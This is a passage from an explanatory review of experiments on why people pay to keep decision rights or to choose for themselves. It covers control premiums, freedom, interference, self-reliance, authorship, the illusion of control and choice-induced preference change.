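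Real principals may care about more than average payoffs, since they may dislike risk or want the agent to do well. Bartling and colleagues therefore didn't calculate the value of each lottery themselves. They used each principal's decisions to construct a control lottery, which both players face if she keeps the right, and a delegation lottery, which they face if the agent just meets her minimum and picks the version he prefers. In the example, the control lottery is the one in step 1 with the agent's payoffs added. The delegation lottery gives the principal 190 or 100 points and the agent about 178 or 58 after paying for his effort.

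In the second part of the experiment, each principal saw her 20 lotteries in random order, with no mention of the game, and stated the smallest guaranteed payment she would accept instead of each one. Each lottery still included another participant's payoffs, so generosity or envy could affect her answers as it had in the game.

If C is the control lottery, D is the delegation lottery, V is the value she puts on a lottery outside the game, and v is the intrinsic value of the decision right, then her minimum effort implies, in the simplest case:

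V(C) + v = V(D), so v = V(D) − V(C).

A person who cared only about payoffs would value both lotteries equally. On average, principals valued the delegation lottery 16.7% more than the control lottery.

That average covers ten games with different payoffs. Five of them doubled every payoff in the other five, because Bartling and colleagues expected the right to be worth more when more was at stake. The games also varied in how far the players' interests conflicted. Some political scientists hold that a person has power only if their choices affect someone who wants something else, so if people valued the right only under conflict, that would look like a taste for power. In two of the games, both versions of the project paid both players the same, so the players could disagree only about effort.

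In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) also found that decision rights had significant intrinsic value in both France and Japan.

The design's weak point is that a principal who sets her minimum too high because she misjudges the odds will produce the same gap as one who likes being in charge. Bartling and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by letting each principal revise her decisions after seeing the two lotteries that followed from them. The decision right also combined several things, since its holder chose the version of the project, did the work, affected another person's earnings and rolled the dice that decided whether the project succeeded.

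### Choosing between equally good options

Choosing can't lead to a better result if all the options are equally good. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) built their experiment in *Choosing (not) to choose* around this fact.

They write a person's utility as V(x, p, c). Here x is the option the person ends up with, p is the price of choosing, and c is 1 if the person chooses and 0 if a delegate does. They split this into two parts:

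V(x, p, c) = U(x, p) + Δ(x, p, c)

U is the value of the option and the money, and Δ is the value of everything else that depends on who chose. The researchers set Δ to zero when the delegate chooses, so Δ measures the value of choosing relative to delegating. A positive Δ could therefore mean that a person enjoys choosing or dislikes having someone else choose.

Now let π(x) be the chance, in the person's own opinion, that the delegate would pick x. The instrumental value of choosing is the difference between the best option and what the delegate would pick on average:

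B = max U(x, p) − Σ π(x) U(x, 0)

An experimenter can't observe π. But if every option is worth the same amount, u, when choosing is free, then the delegate's pick and the person's own pick are both worth u, whatever π is. B is therefore zero, and the person's opinion of the delegate doesn't matter.

Suppose the outcome itself is worth u whether a person chooses or delegates, choosing adds a fixed amount d, and paying p to keep the choice subtracts p. Keeping the choice is then worth u + d − p and delegating is worth u, so the person keeps the choice whenever p is less than d. The highest price they will pay is therefore d, the intrinsic value of choosing.

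#### Finding the two options

Freundt and colleagues used lotteries because the prizes could be adjusted in small steps. Lottery A stayed the same throughout, with a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600, an average of 1,350. Lottery B paid either 600 points or a larger prize, each with a 50% chance. Participants chose between A and B ten times while a computer program varied B's larger prize to find the point at which they switched.

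Someone who cared only about the average would switch when the prize reached 2,100 points, because B then also pays 1,350 on average. A more cautious person might not switch until it reached 2,300. Each participant therefore got a version of B that matched their own attitude to risk. The program also inserted some choices to check for consistency, since people who contradict themselves have no clear switching point.

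In the second stage, participants could choose between their two matched lotteries or delegate the choice to another participant, who earned a fixed sum whatever the outcome. Choosing sometimes cost up to 600 points and sometimes earned up to 600, so the experiment could also measure a dislike of choosing.

#### What people paid

The researchers recruited participants online in 2021 and 2022. They excluded 370 people whose choices gave no usable switching point, which left 1,422. On average, participants would pay 67 points to choose, or 5% of the average value of lottery A, but the median was 12 points.

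| Attitude to choosing | Share of participants | Average payment within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 184 points |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | none |
| Would pay to delegate | 27.1% | 119 points |

Although the average was 67 points, more than a quarter of the participants would rather pay than choose between two lotteries they liked equally well.

The method depends on participants being indifferent between the two lotteries. The researchers note that, among the 743 people who chose between them, almost exactly half took each one. This doesn't establish indifference, since half of them could have firmly preferred A and the other half B. For the median participant, the estimated prize in lottery B was off by about 25 points. Since the prize comes up half the time, this error makes one lottery about 12 points better than the other, though a delegate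 would sometimes pick the better one anyway. An error of this size could explain a good part of the median payment of 12 points but not the average of 67. The most consistent half of the sample, whose switching points were clearest, would also pay slightly more on average (76 points).

Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland. The average was 43 points and the median was zero. Among the 123 students in the analysis, 45.5% would pay to choose, 31.7% would pay nothing and 22.8% would pay to delegate. The averages in the two settings did not differ significantly.

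The payments were almost unrelated to scores on standard questionnaires about autonomy, self-efficacy (belief in one's own abilities) or the desire for control. Freundt and colleagues think this is because the questionnaires mostly measure how much control people feel they have, whereas the experiment measures how much they want to choose. They may be right, but the desire-for-control questionnaire also more or less measures how much people want to choose. How much people like choosing between lotteries may also be a poor predictor of how much they want to choose their job or doctor.

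#### Delegating to a coin

A further experiment, with usable data from 195 participants, replaced the human delegate with a coin toss. Participants would pay an average of 33 points to keep the choice, about half as much as with a human delegate. This amount was significantly above zero in the full group, but not among the 97 most consistent participants, who averaged 15 points.

It is debatable whether people lose a choice when they leave it to a coin. They can be seen as choosing a fifty-fifty mixture of the two lotteries, but they also give up deciding which one they get. The result suggests that it matters who or what makes the choice for them. Although a coin is a very simple machine, this is relevant to delegating choices to machines.

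### What else could explain the premium?

The control premium in Freundt and colleagues' experiment is smaller than in the earlier ones. They see this as a sign that their method removes other motives that inflated the earlier figures. The smaller premium fits that explanation, but the percentages are not strictly comparable. Owens and colleagues measured a share of the expected earnings from a bet, while Bartling and colleagues measured a gap between two stated valuations. The tasks also differed, and a person may care more about running a project than about picking a lottery.

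Ambiguity aversion is a serious concern in the quiz experiment, but much less so in the two later designs. In Bartling and colleagues' game, a principal compares lotteries with known odds when she sets her minimum. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, a participant doesn't know which lottery the delegate will pick, but this doesn't matter if both are equally good.

Regret could affect the payments even when the lotteries are equally good beforehand, since one of them may turn out better. A person who chooses badly may blame themselves, which is a reason to delegate, and a person who delegates may later wish they hadn't. Because these feelings depend on who chose, they belong in Δ, and regret is better seen as one possible source of the intrinsic value of choosing than as an alternative to it.

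Attitudes to randomness are a more awkward problem for Freundt and colleagues. Their calculation assumes that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either of them, which isn't true for everyone. In earlier experiments by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, 29% of participants paid to have chance pick between two options, close to the 27% who paid to delegate in Freundt and colleagues' experiment. The economic theory behind such behaviour also allows for people who like two options equally but dislike not knowing which they will get. They would pay to choose even if they didn't care about autonomy.

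People paid half as much to avoid the coin as to avoid another person, which is some evidence that dislike of randomness doesn't explain the whole effect. Even if all 33 points in the coin experiment reflect that dislike, 34 points, or 2.5% of the value of the lottery, can be attributed to the delegate being human. The comparison isn't perfect, because participants knew the coin's odds but not the other person's.

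The stakes in these experiments were also low. Online, 67 points were worth less than 7 pence, and people may indulge a whim when it costs so little but not when it costs much more. The London premium was £3.15, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues paid participants the average of ten randomly drawn decisions, so all the refusals to delegate together cost a typical participant only about 70 pence.

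Some evidence suggests that the premium survives higher stakes. Each point in the Fribourg laboratory was worth several times as much as a point online, yet students gave up a broadly similar number of points. Bartling and colleagues paid an average of 75 Swiss francs, about $80 at the time, and still found a gap of 16.7%. But the students comparing job offers mostly gave up the choice once keeping it cost them $2 out of a possible $9. The stakes in all these experiments were far lower than those of a mortgage or an operation.

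### Is paying to choose a mistake?

If people pay to choose because they overrate their own ability, they lose money by mistake, and advice might make them better off. Owens and colleagues point out that it is much less clear what to conclude about people who know the odds and pay anyway. They may be buying something they like.

Participants' behaviour looks more like a preference than confusion. Confused people would probably be less sensitive to price. In the quiz experiment, 82% of participants acted as if they had a fixed limit on what they would give up, and hardly anyone bet on themselves when it was very costly. In the job-offer experiment, fewer students kept the choice as its price rose. Confusion should also be most common among inconsistent participants, yet the most consistent people in Freundt and colleagues' sample were willing to pay at least as much as the rest. The principals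 in Bartling and colleagues' game also saw both lotteries before they confirmed their decisions.

The preference for choosing may be a mistake when it comes from a rule of thumb applied where it doesn't help. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people value choice partly because choosing for oneself usually brings better results. Insisting on picking between two shapes when the outcome is random could be a case where that rule fails. A person who understood this might be glad to be stopped.

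But the origin of a taste doesn't settle whether satisfying it is good for a person. People probably like sweet food because sugar was once a scarce source of energy, and someone who isn't short of energy can still enjoy a cake. Whether choosing was good for participants depends on whether they got anything from it, such as pleasure or a feeling of independence, or only acted out of habit, and the amounts they paid can't show which.

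Even a genuine preference for choosing may not show that having the choice makes people better off. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge, following the economists Douglas Bernheim and Dmitry Taubinsky, that their experiment shows only what people prefer once they have been offered the chance to delegate. A participant might pay 67 points because handing her decision to a stranger would feel like giving in, but she might not have minded if the stranger had picked a lottery without anyone asking her. The 67 points would then measure how much she dislikes handing over the choice, and she might be just as well off, or better off, if she had never had the choice. The same problem arose with Norma and her guilt.

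For many people, the control premium seems to be a real preference rather than a miscalculation. That is a good reason not to take choices away from people who are willing to pay to keep them, but it doesn't show how much better off they are for having chosen. For example, an employer deciding whether to let staff pick their own pension funds could use such an experiment to learn how much they would pay to keep that choice. To learn whether they would be happier than colleagues who were simply given a fund, the employer would have to compare the two groups.

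## What is it about choosing that people value?

Suppose Anna and Ben are about to watch a film together, and Anna gets to pick it. Her taste determines what she watches, which gives her a kind of freedom. It also determines what Ben watches, which gives her power over him. Ben's taste doesn't determine what she watches, so she is protected from his interference. She can carry out her own plan without depending on anybody, which some economists call self-reliance. She may also like having made the choice herself, even if Ben would have picked the same film. Or she may wrongly believe that films turn out better when she picks them.

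These motives usually occur together. Bartling and colleagues, for example, acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether their principals wanted to affect someone else's earnings or to avoid having someone else affect theirs. Later experimenters have tried to remove one motive at a time and see whether people still pay as much to choose.

### Freedom, power and interference

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, define three of these motives by whose tastes determine whose outcome. You have freedom to the extent that your tastes determine your own outcome, and power to the extent that they determine someone else's. You experience interference to the extent that someone else's tastes determine your outcome. In a two-person firm where the boss makes every decision, the boss has freedom and power, and the subordinate experiences only interference. If each makes one decision that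 affects both, each has some freedom and power and experiences some interference.

In its simplest form, their measure of freedom compares the chance of an outcome o once we know the person's taste t with its chance before we know it:

freedom = the average of log₂ [P(o | t) / P(o)] over all combinations of taste and outcome.

Suppose Anna is equally likely to want a comedy or a thriller. If she picks, the chance of a comedy is 1/2 before we know her mood and 1 once we know she wants a comedy. The same holds for thrillers, so her freedom is log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1. If Ben picks without knowing her mood, the chance stays at 1/2 whatever she wants, and her freedom is log₂(1) = 0. Interference uses the same formula with Ben's taste and Anna's outcome, and power uses it with Anna's taste and Ben's outcome.

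If Anna were equally likely to want any of four kinds of film, her freedom would be 2, so the measure rises with the number of options she might want. Someone who always wants a comedy scores zero however many films are on offer, unless we also count tastes they might have had, which the theory allows.

#### The card game

Neri and Rommeswinkel ran their experiment in Cologne in 2013 with 244 students, half of whom bid for the right to pick a card. In a typical round, one of two cards was worth 75 points to the bidder and the other 25. The bidder offered between 0 and 100 points, and a computer drew a random number. If the offer was at least as high as that number, the bidder paid that many points and picked a card. Otherwise the other player picked from a similar pair. Each player saw only their own card values, and bidders saw theirs only after bidding.

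A winning bidder gets the good card, worth 75. Losing gives an even chance of 75 or 25, because the other player picks whichever card suits them and knows nothing about the bidder's side. Someone who cares only about average earnings should therefore bid 75 − 50 = 25. A cautious person should bid more. If they value that chance at only 45, they should bid 75 − 45 = 30.

To account for people's caution about risk, Neri and Rommeswinkel later asked everyone to choose between such gambles and fixed sums, with no other player involved. On average, people had bid about 14 points more than these answers implied. After fitting a model to each person's choices, the researchers estimated the intrinsic value of the decision right at roughly 20% of the difference between the good and bad payoffs.

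If people want power, they should bid more when their pick affects the other player. The bidder's pick affected the other player in half the rounds. In the other half, the other player got 70 points whichever card the bidder picked. Bids did not differ significantly between the two.

If people want freedom, they should bid less when winning gives them nothing to choose. One group of bidders played a version in which the winner got a single card that was always worth the higher amount. Winning still protected them from the other player's decision but gave them no choice to make. After allowing for caution, they overbid about as much as the other bidders.

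Neri and Rommeswinkel concluded that the remaining explanation, a dislike of interference, best explained the behaviour of between 56% and 77% of bidders, depending on the version of the game. The lower figure comes from the two-card versions, where a wish for freedom would have produced the same bids. Only the single-card version distinguishes the two motives, and the researchers had usable estimates for just 22 bidders in it.

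With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate preference for freedom. The bidders who best fitted the interference model overbid by an average of about 19 points in one typical round. The margin of error is wide enough that the freedom to pick a card could account for 8 or 9 of those points.

### Do people want power when they can see its effects?

The card game gave bidders little reason to value power over the other player. People who enjoy power probably want to see its effects, but bidders never learned which card the other player wanted, so they couldn't know whether they had helped or harmed that player.

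Other experiments suggest that some people will pay for power over others. Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, reviews a power game by Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman in which people paid for a right that only let them set another player's payoff. In another experiment, by Seda Ertac and colleagues, participants paid to make a risky decision for someone else, though they paid more to make their own. Power therefore seems to motivate people, but it doesn't seem to explain much of what they pay to control their own outcomes.

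Freedom may also matter more than the card game suggests. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,902 people in 10 countries, who compared sets of options as spectators, unaffected by the result. An overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake, and most judged how much freedom a set offered by the number of options in it. But the spectators gave up nothing by favouring freedom, whereas the bidders in Cologne were spending their own points.

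### Self-reliance

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) also studied why people keep decision rights. They used Bartling and colleagues' game and lotteries, but compared human delegates with a computer program.

They distinguish three motives. Independence is an aversion to being affected by another person's decision, close to what Neri and Rommeswinkel call a dislike of interference. Power is the desire to affect another person's payoff or decide for them. Self-reliance is the desire to carry out one's own decision, which a person could have even with nobody else around.

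The principal could therefore face one of three opponents:

- Another participant, so that all three motives could operate.
- A program deciding on behalf of a participant who had no say. Principals could still want power over that participant, or self-reliance, but no human decision could affect them.
- A program on its own, which left only self-reliance.

The program always picked the project that paid its own side more, and it chose its effort at random. Principals knew this.

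The researchers then split the value of the right against a person into three parts. Independence is that value minus the value of the right against a program acting for someone. Power is the value against a program acting for someone minus the value against a program alone. Self-reliance is what principals would pay to keep control from the program alone. The figures below come from 274 principals, and 100 points were worth €2.50 in France or 300 yen in Japan.

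| | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the right against a person | 41.3 points | 19.3 points |
| Against a program acting for a person | 42.4 points | 31.4 points |
| Against a program alone (self-reliance) | 36.5 points | 40.9 points |
| Independence (first row minus second) | −1.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Power (second row minus third) | 5.9 points | −9.5 points |

Self-reliance was the only motive with a clearly positive value in either country. In Japan, the values of independence and power were both negative, but only weakly significant. Japanese principals valued the right to decide about twice as highly when the other party was a computer program as when it was a person, the opposite of what we would expect if they disliked human interference.

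Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux ran additional treatments to test whether principals were trying to avoid the program's randomness, and found no significant effect.

### Do the two experiments contradict each other?

The two teams' results can be partly reconciled, because the teams define freedom and self-reliance differently and one could matter without the other. Freedom requires alternatives, whereas self-reliance requires only a decision of one's own to carry out. The principals had already picked a project and an effort level when they decided whether to keep control, but the bidders in Cologne didn't yet know which card they would want. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux suggest that the wish to carry out a decision already made may crowd out the wish for independence, while the wish to have a choice does not.

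But the definitions can't explain everything, because independence and dislike of interference are nearly the same thing. Principals facing a program still valued decision rights at 36 to 41 points, so avoiding human interference can't be the only reason people keep them. Nor can people care only about carrying out their own decisions, since bidders with a single card didn't bid less even though they had no card to choose.

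| | Neri and Rommeswinkel | Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux |
|---|---|---|
| How people keep the right | They bid points before knowing which card they will want | They set the effort they require from the agent, with their own plan already made |
| Who decides otherwise | Always another participant | Another participant or a program |
| What the researchers remove | Power, and in one version freedom as well | Human decisions, and in one version the other person as well |
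| What they never remove | Protection from interference | The chance to carry out one's own decision |
| The motive they find | Dislike of interference | Self-reliance |

The last two rows show that the winning motive in each experiment was the one present in every version. The researchers measured that motive by comparing behaviour in a game with the values that people gave to lotteries outside it. Anything else that makes people bid too high, or demand too much effort, would therefore count as dislike of interference in Cologne and as self-reliance in France and Japan. For example, a principal might misjudge the odds whether she faces a person or a program. Neri and Rommeswinkel acknowledge this limitation in their own experiment but think it unlikely to explain the result, because researchers have found similar premiums in quite different games.

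Each team's findings about what it removed are therefore more reliable than the name it gave to what was left. Removing the choice of card made no detectable difference, and neither did removing the human decision-maker, at least in France. Both results would make sense if people dislike having anyone or anything else settle their affairs, or if they tend to overpay for control in complicated games.

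### Choosing between equally good lotteries

Meemann's experiment, part of a doctoral thesis at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, avoids comparing a game with a set of lotteries. Like Freundt and colleagues, Meemann asked people what they would pay to choose between two lotteries they liked equally well. Participants could offer 1 to 20 points, worth 5 euro cents each, or decline.

If a participant didn't get the right to choose, a delegate decided instead. Depending on the group, the delegate was a computer choosing at random, another participant, or another participant who knew the first one's score on a test of attitudes to risk. Meemann included the last delegate to test for an aversion to paternalism, since someone who knew the score might seem to be deciding what was good for the participant.

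The 107 participants offered money in 52% of decisions, and the average offer was 5.5 points, or about 27 cents. That average is hard to interpret because nobody could offer less than zero, so careless answers could only raise it, and people who would have paid to avoid choosing counted as zeros. The comparisons between delegates are more informative, since this problem affects all three groups. The averages below leave out 12 people who never offered anything.

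| Who would choose otherwise | Average offer, gains | Average offer, losses |
|---|---|---|
| A computer, at random | 6.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Another participant | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Another participant who knew their risk score | 6.9 points | 7.5 points |

For gains, the amounts people offered to keep the choice from a person and from a computer did not differ significantly, as in the French results. For losses, they offered more to keep it from a person. Meemann concluded that the main motive is self-determination, or the desire to cause and control one's own outcomes, and that a dislike of interference adds to it only for losses. The evidence for an aversion to paternalism was weaker, because whether the delegate knew the risk score made no significant difference once Meemann controlled for participants' other characteristics.

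The "losses" differed from the gains only in presentation. Participants received 250 points and the lotteries then took some away, leaving them with the same final amounts. Offers against an uninformed person were almost identical for gains and losses, but offers against the computer were 2 points lower for losses. The result may therefore be more about participants being content to leave losses to chance than about resenting other people.

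In an experiment on teams covered in Meemann's review, Justin Buffat, Matthias Praxmarer and Matthias Sutter found no evidence that belonging to a team changed the intrinsic value of decision rights. If that holds up, the value can't depend entirely on having sole control, because team members share the decision.

### Authorship

In all these experiments, the person who keeps control can still affect something, even if only which of two equally good lotteries gets played. Lübbecke and Schnedler (2019), in *Don't Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship*, removed even that influence to test whether people would pay to produce a result themselves when it would be the same either way.

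They paired 604 students at the University of Paderborn in Germany. One member of each pair, the agent, tried to solve a logic puzzle that looked hard but was fairly easy. A correct solution earned both members a bonus. The procedure then went as follows:

1. The agent submits a solution.
2. The other member, whom the researchers call the paternalist, decides whether to pay to replace it with the correct one. The paternalist doesn't know whether the agent's solution is right, and doesn't need to know the answer.
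3. The agent learns whether her own solution was correct.
4. She decides whether to pay 10 cents to reject any replacement and have her own solution count.

The agent made the last decision before learning whether the paternalist had intervened. The decision took effect only if the paternalist had done so, but this order let the researchers observe it for every agent, including those whose paternalist did not intervene.

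If an agent has solved the puzzle, the same correct solution goes in and she gets the same bonus whether she accepts the replacement or rejects it, but rejecting it costs her 10 cents. If she rejects it, she can't be gambling on her own ability, because she knows she was right. She can't be trying to punish the paternalist for doubting her, because the paternalist gets the bonus either way. And she isn't keeping her options open, because refusing gives her no further decision.

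The replacement changes only whose solution earned the money. Of the 225 agents who had solved the puzzle, 49 (about 22%) paid to reject it.

#### Was it a mistake?

Some people click the wrong button in any experiment. To estimate how many, Lübbecke and Schnedler later had most participants choose between two lists of the coins they could be paid in. The lists contained the same coins in a different order, but one cost 10 cents more. About 3.5% of the agents who had solved the puzzle chose the more expensive list, far fewer than had rejected the replacement.

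In the 2019 sessions, the researchers also asked how much agents would pay. Those who rejected the replacement would give up €2.10 on average, about 26% of their €8 bonus. But nearly four-fifths of successful agents wouldn't pay even 10 cents. Counting them as zeros, the average across all successful agents was less than 50 cents.

The coin lists may understate the error rate. Another 77 agents got the puzzle wrong, and 10 of them (13%) also paid to reject the correct solution, even though they had already learned that their answers were wrong and rejecting it cost them their entire bonus. They may have cared so much about authorship that they preferred an honest failure to a bonus they hadn't earned, or they may have misunderstood the decision. People who fail a logic puzzle may be more easily confused than people who solve it, but 13% is uncomfortably close to some of the rejection rates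 among the successful agents.

#### Who is watching?

An agent might reject help because she wants to impress the paternalist, by showing either that she could solve the puzzle or that she doesn't accept interference. Lübbecke and Schnedler therefore varied what the paternalist would find out.

| What the paternalist learns | Agents who rejected the replacement | Motives that remain |
|---|---|---|
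| Only whether the agent rejected it | 24% | Showing competence, showing authorship, authorship itself |
| Whether she rejected it and whether she was right | 26% | Showing authorship, authorship itself |
| Only whether she was right | 14% | Authorship itself |

Telling the paternalist that the agent had been right didn't reduce rejections, so agents apparently weren't trying to prove their competence. Hiding the rejection from the paternalist reduced the rejection rate by 12 percentage points. Lübbecke and Schnedler concluded that some agents wanted the paternalist to know they had earned the bonus themselves, while others wanted to have earned it even if nobody knew.

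The evidence for the first group is borderline. The fall from 26% to 14% is just significant at the 5% level in a test for a decrease only (p = 0.05), but not in a test for a change in either direction (p = 0.1). The second group is 10 of 71 people (14%), which is well above the error rate from the coin lists but about the same as the 13% of unsuccessful agents who gave up their bonus.

The wording may also have affected agents' choices. The German instructions described the paternalist's action as "interference" and asked agents whether they wanted to "resist" it. Lübbecke and Schnedler point out that such language could put off people who dislike confrontation, as well as encourage those who want to resist. It also makes it harder to tell whether an agent who pays to keep her own solution values being its author or dislikes someone meddling with it. Having a computer replace the solution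 might have helped separate these motives, but the researchers wanted a human partner so that agents would have someone to signal to.

Even so, some successful agents in the experiment paid. If the outcome is just the bonus, neither player's tastes affected what these agents received, so by Neri and Rommeswinkel's measure they couldn't gain freedom or avoid interference by paying. Unless all of them were confused, the experiment shows, as the card game can't, that people can care about who produced a result even when it would have been exactly the same without them.

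### Do people think their own choices are luckier?

A person may also pay to choose because they wrongly think that choosing improves their chances. The psychologist Ellen Langer named this the illusion of control in 1975. Meemann quotes its definition as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant".

In Langer's best-known experiment, office workers bought lottery tickets for $1 each. Some picked their ticket and others received one. Before the draw, Langer asked what they would sell the ticket for. Those who had picked their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

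The prices don't show what the workers believed about their chances. Someone may refuse to sell a ticket they picked because they would hate to see it win for somebody else. In 2021, Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons reported 17 experiments, with more than 10,000 people, that directly tested whether choosing makes people feel more likely to win. It rarely did, and when it did, it was because some participants already believed, mistakenly, that the options differed. So a person may pay to pick a ticket because they think number 7 is lucky, without thinking that picking it makes it lucky.

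Either belief would make someone willing to pay for a choice that can't help them. In a 2017 experiment by Randolph Sloof and Ferdinand von Siemens, participants could pay to choose between two identical lotteries themselves instead of leaving the choice to another participant who knew no more than they did. They paid €0.80 on average, which Meemann puts at 8% of average earnings. Sloof and von Siemens attributed this to the illusion of control, and Lübbecke and Schnedler find their argument convincing.

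If that is right, the illusion of control could in principle account for all of some control premiums, since Freundt and colleagues found a premium of only 5% in a very similar task. But someone who trusts their own luck should pay as much to stop a coin from choosing for them as to stop a person. Participants in that study paid about half as much when the alternative was a coin, so by this reasoning the illusion explains at most half of the premium there.

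Mistaken beliefs have explained less of the premium when researchers have measured them separately. Correcting for overconfidence reduced the premium in Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' experiment by only about a fifth for gains and a sixth for losses. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux asked principals what they would pay to stop a pair of electronic dice themselves, when the numbers changed too fast for anyone to aim. About two-thirds would pay nothing, and the average offer, including zeros, was under 4 points. Principals who offered one point more for the dice valued the decision right only about 0.27 points more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. If taken at face value, this estimate would mean that the illusion of control accounts for about 1 point of a premium of 19 to 42. But a single question about dice is a crude test, and it may miss people who trust their judgement about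 projects but not their luck with dice.

Meemann used a similar question and found a weak link for gains and none for losses. In the puzzle experiment, illusion of control could not explain any of what successful agents paid, because they already knew their solution was correct.

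## Do people like a thing more because they picked it themselves?

People may come to like a thing more because they picked it. After choosing between two things they liked about equally, people rate the one they chose higher than before and the one they rejected lower. Psychologists call this choice-induced preference change. Researchers who measure what people will pay to choose usually assume instead that the value of each option is fixed. Freundt and colleagues, for example, assumed that a lottery would be worth the same to a participant no matter who picked it.

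### Brehm's toasters and radios

The psychologist Jack Brehm published the classic experiment in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). The participants were 225 female students at the University of Minnesota, who thought they were doing consumer research. Each student rated eight articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment she could choose one of two of them. The experimenter tied up her choice in its box and put it with her belongings, and she then rated all eight again. (Nobody got to keep anything, which only two or three students resented.)

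Before the second rating, students read made-up research reports on some of the articles. Among those who had first rated their two options almost equally and then read about both, the chosen article's rating rose by 0.38 points and the rejected one's fell by 0.41. These figures are corrected for the tendency of high and low ratings to drift back towards the middle. Another 30 students received an article as a gift and read a report on it. After the same correction, their rating of the gift did not change.

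Brehm was testing Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their opinions. A student who has just given up a good radio can feel better by deciding that it wasn't so good. The discomfort should be greater when the options are similarly appealing. Among students who read about both items, the shift was larger when their first ratings of the two were close.

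### Ratings can move when liking doesn't

For decades psychologists took such results as proof that choosing changes what people like. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same pattern appears even if nobody's preferences change.

Suppose 100 people each rate a lamp and a radio at 5. Half of them really like the lamp at 6 and the radio at 4, and the other half the reverse, but small errors in their first ratings hid this. Everyone then chooses the item they like better. When they rate again, their new errors average out to zero, so the chosen item rises to an average of 6 and the rejected one falls to 4, although everyone likes both as much as before. In a group that never chose, researchers couldn't sort people by their real preferences, and both items would still average 5.

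The argument also holds when the two options start with different ratings. Suppose people first rate x above y by D. If their liking is stable and their errors average out, the gap in the second ratings is still D on average. But people who choose x tend to like it more, relative to y, than people who choose y do, so the average second gap is larger than D among those who choose x and smaller than D among those who choose y. In both groups, the chosen option's rating has risen relative to the rejected one's.

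Chen and Risen tested this with 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half the students made this choice before the second ranking, and their chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one. The other half chose after the second ranking, when the choice could not affect it, yet the print they later chose still gained 1.75 places.

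The 40 students who chose last show how this happens. Among the 29 who later chose the print ranked 7th, its lead over the print ranked 9th grew from 2 places to 3.14. Among the 11 who later chose the print ranked 9th, that print ended up 1.36 places ahead. Averaged over all 40 students, the 7th print's lead was 1.9 places, almost the same as the original 2.

Brehm's comparison with the gift group has the same problem. He left out 48 students who had chosen the article they first rated lower, but he couldn't leave out the students in the gift group who would have chosen that way. When he checked these 48, their ratings had, if anything, also moved in favour of the article they chose. Chen and Risen's argument predicts this too, so the check is less reassuring than it seems.

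The objection doesn't rule out a real effect. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The chosen print rose 1.94 places between the two rankings when students chose between them, and 0.94 places when they chose after both. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), but it suggests that choosing might have caused about half of the 1.94-place rise.

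### Choosing between options nobody could see

Another way to meet the objection is to study choices that can't reveal any preference. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked people to rate how happy they would be to holiday at each of 80 destinations, from 1 (unhappy) to 6 (extremely happy). The researchers then told them that the study was about unconscious decision-making, and that the names of two destinations would flash on the screen too briefly to read. To make this convincing, they showed participants a real article on unconscious decision-making.

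A string of symbols flashed up. Participants pressed a left or right button to show which "destination" they preferred, and only then saw two names, such as Greece and Thailand, with a star above the one on the side they had picked. In about three-quarters of the trials, the participant had earlier given both destinations the same rating. At the end, participants rated all 80 destinations again.

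The 21 people in this group rated the destinations they had blindly picked higher than before (p < 0.03), while their ratings of the rejected ones did not change. Two other groups, of 19 and 20 people, learned that a computer was picking for them and pressed a button only to confirm its pick. Their ratings did not change significantly for either the picked or the rejected destinations.

This is close to the comparison we want, because the destinations were the same and only the apparent chooser differed. But the holidays were imaginary, and the rise was small, about a tenth of a point at most. Within the blind-choice group, the difference between picked and rejected destinations was not quite significant. The evidence that the chooser mattered comes from an analysis of all three groups together, in which being picked raised a destination's rating only when participants thought they had picked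 it themselves (p < 0.01).

In a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, republished by Medical Xpress as *Current decisions shape your future preferences* (2010), Sharot called the effect "much smaller" than after ordinary choices. This is probably because Chen and Risen were right about the older experiments. Sharot and colleagues had found that brain activity could predict which of two equally rated holidays a person would choose, so people had real preferences that their ratings didn't show.

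### Later tests

Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, repeated the blind choice with computer-generated faces. Their 20 participants came to like the faces they had supposedly preferred. In *Does pupil dilation indicate cognitive dissonance and strength of attitude change?* (2018), Fries and Mathôt followed the holiday experiment closely, with a plan registered in advance, and found no effect. But they analysed only 18 people, and participants typically didn't believe they had made the choices. They also had no computer-choice group, so their study can't show whether it matters who chooses.

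The largest of these tests also found no effect. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) objected that the blind-choice studies relied on deception, imaginary choices and ratings. They used lotteries with real prizes and measured what people chose later. One target lottery paid £4.70 with a 32% chance and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants first compared it with a plainly worse lottery, such as one with a top prize 20 pence lower, and chose the target. Others compared it with a plainly better one and rejected the target. Everyone then chose between the target and a new lottery that paid £3.70 with a 38% chance and £1.70 otherwise.

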